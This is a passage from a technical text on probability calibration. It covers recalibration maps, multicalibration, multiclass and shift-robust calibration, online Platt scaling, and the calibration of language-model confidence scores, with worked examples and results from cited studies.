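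Perez-Lebel and colleagues then tested six existing language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods, including the more elaborate scaling-binning. Fine-tuning and stacking, which also use the text itself, did better still. Fine-tuning here meant retraining the network's last layer, and stacking meant training a new model on the text's features together with the old model's output. However, stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The researchers concluded that better recalibration methods soon stop improving decisions, and that further gains must come from reducing the grouping loss.

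### Ranking

The same limit applies to ranking. Strictly increasing maps keep cases in the same order, and isotonic maps can create ties but never reverse two cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that any threshold on the output of a non-decreasing map selects the same cases as some threshold on the original score. So the map gives no new choices to someone who only wants to pick the highest-scoring cases.

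Ties worsen the ranking, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, if the original order was right, and improve it if the order was wrong. If four equally common scores have true frequencies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, merging them into a lower and an upper pair reduces the area from 0.85 to 0.80. In the earlier example with frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the upper two scores are in the wrong order and the area is 0.59. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.64 by merging them, and histogram binning with one bin per score raises it to 0.69 by reversing them.

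Histogram binning is the only one of the four methods that can correct a wrong order in one part of the scale while keeping the order elsewhere, but it cannot separate cases in the same bin. The patients with a score of 0.7 are all tied, so the area under the ROC curve among them is 0.5. Ranking the first group above the second would raise it to 0.74, but that requires knowing which group each patient belongs to.

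### Calibration within many groups

If the group is on record, we can use it in the map. Instead of g(s), the calibrator chooses a function of the score and the group z together:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(y_i,\,g(s_i,z_i)\bigr).$$

With enough data and no restriction on g, the minimiser is the frequency of the event for each combination of score and group, so the patients get 0.9 and 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) propose a method of this type that uses the regions from the grouping-loss estimate as groups. On the hate-speech data, it took much less computation than stacking but produced a smaller improvement than stacking or fine-tuning.

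A separate value for every combination becomes impractical when groups overlap. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give about a million combinations, most of them with no held-out cases. Multicalibration asks for less. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, it requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each one. If b(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[b(x)\,(y-p)\mid p=v\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every group } b \text{ and reported value } v .$$

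Hébert-Johnson and others introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination. They proved that for any collection of large groups, there is an approximately multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

Their algorithm looks for a group and a reported value that differs from the frequency among those cases, changes the report to match the frequency, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared loss by PΔ², where P is the cases' share of the population and Δ is the difference between their frequency and the report. For the patients, correcting the first group lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and correcting the second lowers it by another 0.02, which removes the whole grouping loss. Correcting one group can make the reports less accurate for another that overlaps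 with it. But the loss can't fall below 0, so the process must end if each correction lowers it by some minimum amount.

According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the same approach works for any proper loss. Multicalibration therefore need not make predictions less accurate if the user accepts a more complex model.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse a version that looks more like ordinary training. In each round, a learning algorithm minimises squared loss with the previous round's prediction u added to the original features. The result depends on the function class.

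- If the class can add a constant to u for everyone in a group, each group's average prediction ends up approximately right.
- If it can also limit that change to an interval of u, the predictions become approximately multicalibrated once someone rounds them to a grid.

The difference matters for a group whose probabilities are 0.1 too high at low scores and 0.1 too low at high ones. The group's average is already right, so adding the same constant to every probability can't correct these errors. The final rounding is also needed in general, because without it the ECE can stay large, as it did when tiny differences gave every case its own reported probability.

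### When multicalibration is worth the data

Multicalibration needs many labelled cases. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that reaching an error of ε takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases with the best known methods and at least $1/\varepsilon^4$ with the usual correction algorithms. At these rates, halving the error takes 8 or 16 times as much data. Their own method does not necessarily need less data.

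Cases held back for multicalibration can't also be used for training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and others from 2024 in which, for some tasks and groups, models with only ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, were better calibrated within groups than multicalibrated models trained on less data. Theory partly explains this result. For some sufficiently rich function classes, such as large neural networks, minimising the loss already produces multicalibration for groups that smaller networks can represent. But a user can't tell from the theory how much smaller those networks must be, or therefore which groups are covered.

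These results suggest that multicalibration adds little when a flexible model has learned from plenty of data that include the group features. It can help more when someone applies an existing model to new material and can't retrain it, as often happens with language models. The grouping-loss estimates fit this pattern, since they were near zero on familiar images and topics and clearly positive on unfamiliar ones.

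### Three meanings of calibration with several classes

With three or more classes, a classifier reports a vector of probabilities that add up to 1. Calibration can then apply to different parts of the vector.

- Top-class calibration, also known as confidence calibration, considers only the most probable class.
- Classwise calibration requires each class k to occur in a fraction v of the cases where its own probability is v.
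- Full calibration requires all the class frequencies to match the vector among cases with the same whole vector.

Full calibration implies both top-class and classwise calibration. Top-class calibration can hold even when the other probabilities are wrong. For example, if a classifier reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), only the top class's probability is correct. Classwise calibration is usually stricter than top-class calibration, but Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with forty cases, ten for each of four predicted vectors.

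| Reported probabilities | Cases in each class |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Every class is calibrated on its own. For example, the first class has a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 8 of those 20 cases belong to it. But the top class has a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows and is correct in only 7 of those 20 cases.

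Full calibration is hard to check because few cases share the same whole vector of predicted probabilities. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, consider full calibration often impractical to measure with more than four classes.

### How rescaling undoes calibration

Isotonic regression and histogram binning handle one probability at a time. The usual way to extend them to several classes, called one-versus-rest, is to fit a separate map for each class, treating all other classes as the non-event, and then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Each map depends only on its own class's score.

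Suppose a classifier produces only two vectors, equally often, and we have unlimited held-out data.

| | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| True frequencies | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| One map per class | 0.65, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.50, 0 |
| After rescaling | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.43, 0 |

The first class has a score of 0.6 in both vectors, so its map must output the average frequency, 0.65. Before rescaling, all three classes are calibrated, but the probabilities add up to 0.85 for the first vector and 1.15 for the second. After rescaling, every probability except the 0 is wrong. The ECE, averaged over the three classes, rises from 0 to 0.034.

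The rescaled vectors are still closer to the true frequencies. The average squared distance, added up over the classes, falls from 0.0225 to 0.0052, because dividing by the sum brings in some information from the other scores. So rescaling improves the Brier score here, even though it undoes the calibration. It can also make predictions much worse, as it did with CalArena's histograms for 1,000 classes.

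### Isotonic regression that allows for rescaling

Arad and Rosset avoid the problem by including the division in the loss. Their normalisation-aware flattened isotonic regression (NA-FIR) uses a single non-decreasing function g for all classes and minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{g(s_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k}g(s_{i,k})},$$

where $s_{i,k}$ is the score of class k in case i and $y_i$ is the correct class. In the example, the values g(0) = 0, g(0.2) = 1 and g(0.4) = g(0.6) = 8 reproduce the true frequencies exactly. The first vector becomes 8/10, 1/10 and 1/10, and the second becomes 8/16, 8/16 and 0.

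The division makes the problem non-convex, so pool-adjacent-violators no longer finds the best solution. NA-FIR starts from that algorithm's blocks and then searches by making small random changes to their values. Because g is the same for every class, the method assumes that every class's scores are distorted in the same way.

Their second method, sorted cumulative isotonic regression (SCIR), sorts each vector from the highest score to the lowest. It then estimates the probability that the correct class is among the top r, using a function that never falls as r or the sum of the top r scores rises. For scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sums for the top one, two and three classes are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The probability of the third-ranked class is the estimate for the top three minus the estimate for the top two, and the probabilities of all the classes automatically add up to 1.

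Arad and Rosset compared seven calibrators on 75 models for four image and three text datasets. The table gives average ranks by log loss for five of the calibrators and for the uncalibrated scores, where 1 is best and 8 is worst.

| Dataset | NA-FIR | SCIR | One-versus-rest isotonic | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling | No calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
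| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Food-101 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| R52 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

NA-FIR had the best average rank on five of the seven datasets, while one-versus-rest isotonic regression did worse than no calibration on five of the seven. Temperature scaling did best on Food-101. Matrix scaling did best on the Yelp reviews, where each class has enough examples to estimate its larger number of parameters well.

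The ranking of calibration methods depends on which definition of calibration is used. For top-class ECE, SCIR had an average rank of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Its log loss was often poor, which Arad and Rosset attribute to probabilities close to 0 where neighbouring cumulative estimates coincide. For classwise ECE, one-versus-rest isotonic regression ranked best on 20 Newsgroups, and temperature scaling ranked best on ImageNet.

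Both new methods are slow with many cases or classes. Temperature scaling took seconds on every dataset, while NA-FIR took about 15 minutes on ImageNet and on the Yelp reviews. SCIR took one second on the Yelp reviews but about two hours on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

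## When the held-out data differ from the data in use

So far we have assumed the fifth premise, that the held-out cases and the new cases come from the same population. But a classifier may stay in use for years while the population it is used on changes. Three kinds of change can move c(s) away from the frequencies on which the map was fitted.

| What changes | What stays the same | Usual name | Remedy |
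|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | The distribution of scores within each outcome class | Label shift | Move all log-odds by one constant |
| The mix of cases | The frequency of the event among cases with the same features | Covariate shift | Reweight the held-out cases |
| How outcomes depend on cases | Possibly nothing | Concept drift | Collect new labels |

### A change in the base rate

As in the derivation of the S-curve, the log-odds of c(s) are the log-odds of the base rate plus a term that depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class. If the base rate moves from π to π′ and these distributions stay the same, the new true calibration function c′ satisfies

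$$\mathrm{logit}\,c'(s)=\mathrm{logit}\,c(s)+\mathrm{logit}\,\pi'-\mathrm{logit}\,\pi .$$

The log-odds move by the same amount at every score.

Advertising companies often create such a change on purpose. Clicks are rare, so they train on all the clicks but only a fraction of the non-clicks. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* justifies this by proving that, when events such as clicks are rare, the information about a model's parameters depends only on the number of events. It also warns that cutting the non-events down to the same number as the events loses information.

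Suppose people click on 3% of 1,000 ads shown, which gives 30 clicks and 970 non-clicks. Dropping nine in ten non-clicks leaves 97, so clicks now make up 30/127 of the training data, or about 24%. A model trained on this sample gives about 24% to an ad whose real chance of a click is 3%. The odds have risen tenfold, from 30:970 to 30:97, and subtracting ln 10, or 2.30, from the log-odds undoes the error. An online derivation by Haupt gives the same correction without logarithms. If p′ is the model's prediction and w the share of non-clicks kept,

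$$p=\frac{p'}{p'+(1-p')/w}.$$

With w = 0.1, a prediction of 0.24 becomes 0.03, 0.5 becomes 0.09 and 0.9 becomes 0.47.

Platt scaling on log-odds, σ(a logit(s) + b), can make this correction exactly, with a = 1 and b = −2.30. Temperature scaling cannot, because it has no intercept, and linear calibration cannot, because the correction is a curved function of s.

The fitted intercept depends on the base rate of the held-out set. If the click rate doubles to 6% and nothing else changes, all log-odds rise by logit(0.06) − logit(0.03) = 0.72, so b should be −1.58. The old map would still assign 3% to ads with a 6% chance of a click. A user can refit the map on recent labelled cases or, if the new rate is known, add 0.72 to the log-odds. Adding this shift also works on the calibrated output of histogram binning or isotonic regression, but it cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

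The new base rate can sometimes be estimated without new labels. If events have an average score of 0.6 and non-events 0.2, and recent unlabelled cases average 0.3, then the new base rate is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25. This calculation is wrong if the scores within either class have changed too.

### A week of advertising data

In *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices*, a paper on fast isotonic regression, Raikova (2026) tested these corrections on data from the advertising company Criteo covering 45.8 million ads shown over seven days. Raikova trained a logistic regression on the first five days, keeping only a tenth of the non-clicks, then fitted the calibration maps on day six and tested them on day seven.

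| Calibration | ECE on day seven |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Log-odds correction for the dropped non-clicks | 0.032 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0080 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0015 |

Without calibration, the predictions averaged 0.67 and the click rate was 0.26. The difference equals the expected calibration error (ECE), so practically all the error was overstatement. The log-odds correction removed more than nine-tenths of the error without using any outcomes from day six. It can't remove errors with other causes, such as a poor fit of the logistic regression or changes since the training days. Platt scaling could also adjust the slope, and isotonic regression could learn the shape of the curve from millions of cases, but its log loss was only 0.0005 lower than that of Platt scaling.

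Raikova also fitted a separate isotonic curve for each of the 280 frequent values of one feature. On ads with those values, this lowered the log loss by 0.0012 more than a single curve did, although ECE rose from 0.0023 to 0.0026. Separate curves can use information that the score leaves out, but ECE does not measure that benefit.

The map was still well calibrated one day later, with an ECE of 0.0015, but users, ads and prices had had little time to change. If the click rate fell from 26% to 20% with no other change, an ad correctly given 0.26 on day six would have a true probability of 0.20, an error forty times the measured ECE. The experiment has only one test day, so it can't show how quickly such errors build up.

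### A change in the mix of cases

The two groups of patients from the previous section show how c(s) can move although nothing changes within either group. Both had a score of 0.7, but 90% of the first group and 50% of the second had the disease. With groups of equal size, c(0.7) was 0.70. If the hospital starts to receive four patients from the second group for every one from the first,

$$c(0.7)=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=0.58 .$$

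The old map still gives 0.70. The value of c(s) can change with the mix of groups only because the groups differ in a way the score does not capture, and the grouping loss measures this difference.

Shifting the log-odds does not fix the problem here. Suppose half of each group has a score of 0.2 instead, and 20% of those patients have the disease in either group. The new mix lowers the overall rate of disease from 45% to 39%, and shifting the log-odds to match changes 0.70 to 0.65 and 0.20 to 0.16. The correct values are 0.58 and 0.20, so the shift leaves the first probability too high and makes the second too low.

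Reweighting the held-out cases gets both right. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, 0.4 for the first group and 1.6 for the second. The weighted frequency at a score of 0.7 is (0.4 × 0.9 + 1.6 × 0.5)/2 = 0.58. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 held-out cases give about the same precision as 735 equally weighted ones.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that act as judges, states two conditions for reweighting. Among cases with the same features, the event must be as frequent in use as in the held-out data, and the held-out set must cover every kind of case met in use. The paper tests changes in the base rate and in the mix of cases as separate hypotheses. If one attempt at reweighting fails, it does not conclude that the relation between features and outcomes has changed, because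 the weights may have been estimated badly.

### Calibrators on distorted and unfamiliar images

Image classifiers are often used on kinds of images that the held-out set did not contain. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperature scaling on clean images and tested it on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. The ECE was low on clean and slightly distorted images but grew significantly with the strength of the distortion. Temperature scaling was still much better than no calibration. Distorting an image does not change its correct label, so only the mix of cases had changed. Weighting the held-out images could not correct for this change, because none of them were distorted.

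*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas older ones were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks. But for EVA, another of them, all four calibrators tested increased ECE at the two strongest levels of distortion, with temperature scaling increasing it by 0.018 and 0.034.

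Correcting a network's underconfidence can make its probabilities less accurate on distorted images. Suppose the network reports 0.7 for images that it classifies correctly 80% of the time, and a calibrator raises the report to 0.8. If distortion lowers the accuracy at that score to 65%, the original report is wrong by 0.05 and the calibrated one by 0.15. Calibration removed the underconfidence that would have offset part of the drop in accuracy. An overconfident network needs lower confidence both to correct its original error and to allow for distortion, which may be why the older ResNet and Vision Transformer kept some of their gains on unfamiliar photographs.

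Two flexible maps, isotonic regression and a spline method, did better than temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, but Hekler and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as the distortion grew. At the strongest level, temperature scaling did better for the Vision Transformer.

Temperature scaling failed even more plainly on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five severity levels, the average ECE of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Using a final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

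Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off under real changes, including new hospital scanners and new ways of staining tissue. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. For single models, adding unrelated images to the held-out set, about one for every ten real cases, helped most. Photographs of textures helped even when the task was to read mammograms. When all the calibrators were fitted with such images included, they did not differ significantly, so the choice of held-out data mattered more than the choice of function class.

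This often made calibration worse on familiar images. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so if the extra images lower the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images, they lower it on familiar ones too. When the researchers averaged the predictions of three models, the extra images did not help, and ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging gave the best results under shift.

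### Updating the map after every case

All these calibrators fit a map once and then keep it fixed. If outcomes keep arriving, the map can be updated. *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (2020) updates Platt's two parameters after each small batch of cases. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update them after every case and analyse the resulting guarantees.

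Online Platt scaling starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves scores unchanged. For each new case it reports p = σ(a logit(s) + b), waits for the outcome y, and computes the gradient of the log loss,

$$g=(p-y)\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{logit}(s)\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Online Newton step then moves a and b against the gradient. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that accumulates past gradients, so the steps become smaller as evidence builds up. Suppose the first case has a score of 0.8 and the event does not occur. With Gupta and Ramdas's settings, a falls to 0.89 and b to −0.08, and the next case with a score of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.76.

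The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total log loss of the online method minus that of the best fixed pair (a, b), chosen with hindsight from all pairs with $a^2+b^2\le B^2$. If all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, then after T cases

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ 2\,(e^{B}+10B)\ln T+1 .$$

For B = 2, the bound is about 0.05 per case after 10,000 cases and 0.0008 after a million. It holds wherever the cases come from, even if an adversary changes the base rate, the mix of cases and the way outcomes depend on them.

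However, the guarantee only compares the method with the best single S-curve, which can itself be miscalibrated, as it was for the two overlapping uniform distributions. If the click rate doubles halfway through, no fixed intercept suits both halves, so a method could match the best single curve and still be poorly calibrated. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the method will adapt quickly, although it did adapt in Gupta and Ramdas's simulations of all three kinds of change. In one simulation, the cases drifted so far from the training data that the classifier's predictions became the opposite of the truth. The fitted slope turned negative, which reversed the predictions.

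### Calibeating

Gupta and Ramdas add a step, which Foster and Hart named calibeating, to correct errors that no S-curve can fix. It groups cases with similar online forecasts. Suppose the current forecast is 0.75, and the event occurred in 85% of earlier cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8. The simplest version, tracking, then outputs 0.85. This is histogram binning applied to the output of online Platt scaling, with the frequencies updated after every outcome. Foster and Hart proved that tracking improves the Brier score by roughly the squared calibration error of the original forecasts, minus a term that shrinks as cases accumulate.

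Tracking does not guarantee calibration. An opponent who sees each forecast could make the event occur exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and every forecaster whose reports are predictable would then be badly miscalibrated. The other version, hedging, escapes by choosing at random between two neighbouring values. The opponent may know the probabilities of the two values but not which one will be drawn. With bins of width ε, the expected calibration error over the T cases is at most

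$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon\sqrt T}.$$

With ten bins, this is 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million. The error is an average over the whole sequence, so mistakes at different times can cancel. For example, reports of 0.5 count as calibrated if the event occurred 30% of the time last year and 70% this year.

Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on four public datasets, which they sorted to create gradual drift, for example by ordering 12,000 bank customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than a map fitted once, and tracking had the lowest, even though only hedging has a calibration guarantee. Refitting ordinary Platt scaling every few hundred cases did almost as well as online Platt scaling on these datasets, but did much worse in some simulations with stronger drift.

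All these methods need outcomes soon after the predictions. A click usually comes within minutes, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then the updates reflect an earlier population. Late outcomes can also bias the calibration map. If a system immediately records every ad without a click as a non-click, the latest data omit later clicks, and the updates make the probabilities too low.

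## Confidence scores from language models

People who use a language model to answer questions often want to know how likely an answer is to be correct. This is a calibration problem with two outcomes, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But an answer in words has no obvious score, and somebody has to decide which answers are correct.

### Three scores and a graded outcome

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives one kind of confidence score. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its score is about 0.68. This is the probability of one exact wording, so if a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", which give the same answer, both scores are too low. Services that return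 only text don't provide these probabilities.

The second score is stated confidence. The user asks the model how sure it is and gets a number, usually from 0 to 100, or a phrase such as "very likely". The third is agreement. The user asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers match, so seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) points out that only stated confidence is the model's own assessment of its answer, and that the other two are calculated from its output.

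Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation because the model must answer every question many times. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses repeated answers only during training. The method measures how much the answers vary, turns that measure into probabilities with Platt scaling, and trains the model to give such estimates directly.

Except for forecasts, the outcome comes from a grader. On a multiple-choice test, the grader can be a program that compares letters. For open questions, it is often a second language model that compares the answer with a reference. For forecasts, the outcome is the event itself, so the labels aren't available until the event is decided.

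### How current models are miscalibrated

Work from 2023, cited in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), found that training on human preferences made language models systematically overconfident. Newer models are overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others.

Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) asked six models to rate their confidence between 0 and 100 in their answers to general-knowledge questions, arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Correct answers are the events for the area under the ROC curve.

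| Model | Commonest value (share of answers) | Share of three commonest | Distinct values | ECE | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
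| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

All six models were overconfident at the confidence score they gave most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave a score of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave 95.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, queried in the summer of 2026, gave probabilities that were too low. Their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 0.5. Yet both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 and 0.74. About 0.08 of each Brier score was calibration error, so a perfect calibration map would bring both down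 to roughly 0.20.

Part of this error may come from the base rate. Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, unlike in the original data. A model that expects fewer to be true will look underconfident. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but worsened their ranking.

Platt scaling worked well here, as its intercept can correct a wrong base rate. It came close to the calibration of Ibis0, a version of the open model Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to minimise the Brier score. But Platt scaling left the ranking unchanged. Training can change how the model weighs the evidence, and it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.77 for the version that answers without reasoning first.

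### A handful of values

The classical methods were designed for scores that vary continuously, but stated confidence takes only a few values. If a model uses the confidence scale as Gemini 3.1 Pro does, about 684 of 1,000 held-out answers will have a confidence of 100. Ten equal-count bins would need 100 answers each, but no boundary can separate answers with the same score, so these 684 must share one bin even though they could fill almost seven.

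Histogram binning then becomes a lookup table with one entry per stated value, or per group of neighbouring values. Isotonic regression becomes the same table with entries merged wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Common values have enough answers for reliable entries. The accuracy at 100, for example, is estimated from 684 answers and has a standard error of about 0.016. But the 14 rarest values share only 79 answers, fewer than six each on average, so their entries are mostly noise unless they are merged.

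In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) measured how much isotonic regression merges confidence values. The study covered 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge science questions and TruthfulQA. Shen fitted separate calibration maps for each of the 22 model-task pairs, using 200 labelled questions per pair. On average, isotonic regression reduced 20.2 distinct confidence values to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. A single value means that the held-out answers with low confidence were, on average, at least as accurate as the rest. Platt scaling kept all the values distinct and had a similar ECE.

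Agreement scores have the same problem. Ten repeated answers can give at most ten different scores, from 0.1 to 1.

Platt scaling on log-odds can't use a confidence of 100% directly, because its log-odds are infinite. The user has to replace it with a value slightly below 100%, and the choice affects the fit. Suppose a model states confidences of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% equally often, and its answers are correct 55%, 60%, 62% and 66% of the time, respectively.

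| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Platt scaling, 100% replaced with 99% | Platt scaling, 100% replaced with 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 95 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The fitted slope falls from 0.14 to 0.05 because the second clipping choice moves the top score much further from the others. But the reported probabilities change by at most about 0.02, so clipping matters most to someone who wants to interpret or reuse the slope.

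### What a perfect map leaves behind

Calibration can achieve little when stated confidence contains little information, as in the same hypothetical model. A lookup table fitted with unlimited data would map the stated values to 0.55, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66. This would reduce the ECE from 0.305 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.331 to 0.237, but reporting the overall accuracy of 0.61 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.238.

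The calibrated probabilities average 0.610 for correct answers and 0.604 for wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve is 0.55, the same as before calibration. A user who accepted only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right would accept none, and lowering the threshold to 50% would mean accepting all of them. The map has corrected the misleading scores, but the calibrated probabilities hardly help the user choose between answers.

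Some of the models in Shen's study were in this position. On ARC, Gemma3-12B answered 89% of questions correctly, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.51. The highest area for any of the 22 pairs was 0.66. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found that rescaling models' ratings of their own summaries moved all the scores close to the base rate. But stated confidence does not always separate correct answers from incorrect ones this poorly. Dai and Wang's larger models had areas of up to 0.88.

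Asking for confidence on a different scale can improve the score itself. When Dai and Wang used a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, every model's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, relative to the difficulty of the task. On their measure, where 1 means that confidence captures all the information used in answering, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79.

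### When the grader is wrong

A calibration map learns the frequency of whatever the labels record. If a grader marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers correct, then answers with a true accuracy r have a recorded accuracy of

$$0.9\,r+0.1\,(1-r)=0.1+0.8\,r .$$

Grading errors can turn a true accuracy of 0.8 into a recorded accuracy of 0.74, and 0.95 into 0.86. In the first case, more labelled answers bring the calibration map's estimate closer to 0.74 rather than to 0.8. A test set labelled by the same grader doesn't reveal the error, because its recorded accuracy is also 0.74.

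If we know the error rates, we can undo the bias by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. To estimate the rates, people have to regrade a sample of the answers. Small mistakes in the estimates do little harm. If we assume 8% instead of 10%, 0.74 becomes 0.79 instead of 0.80. But the correction assumes that the grader is equally reliable at every score. If it makes more mistakes on hard questions, where confidence may be lower, the bias varies with the score.

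Errors can also come from the test itself. Shen noticed that in the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA used for the study, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and a calibrator would have learned to assign every answer a probability of 1. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

### Four maps compared in November 2026

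Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression on Laya, a small language model. Laya reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. It never writes answers, so its scores avoid the heavy ties that occur when models state their confidence and many answers get the same score.

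The data consisted of 1,065 artificial cases that another language model had written and labelled. Khan and Misri divided them into four groups by type of question and number of options. On questions with many options, Laya was overconfident, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 72%. On questions with three to five options, it was slightly underconfident. These errors partly cancelled, so the ECE for all cases together was 0.073, while the average of the four groups' ECEs was 0.143.

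The table gives the average ECE over the groups, from ten random splits of the data into fitting and test cases. The Brier scores come from one of these splits. The last column shows roughly how many labelled cases per group a method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value.

| Map | Average ECE over groups | Brier score | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.184 | – |
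| One temperature for all groups | 0.205 | 0.219 | – |
| One temperature per group | 0.078 | 0.169 | 10 |
| Histogram binning per group | 0.076 | 0.171 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression per group | 0.074 | 0.173 | 80 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.046 | 0.170 | 20 |

A single temperature for all the groups made calibration worse because the groups needed opposite corrections. Within each group, the methods had nearly the same Brier scores and differed mainly in how much data they needed. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, needed the least. It also used the probabilities of all the options, while the other three maps used only the highest probability.

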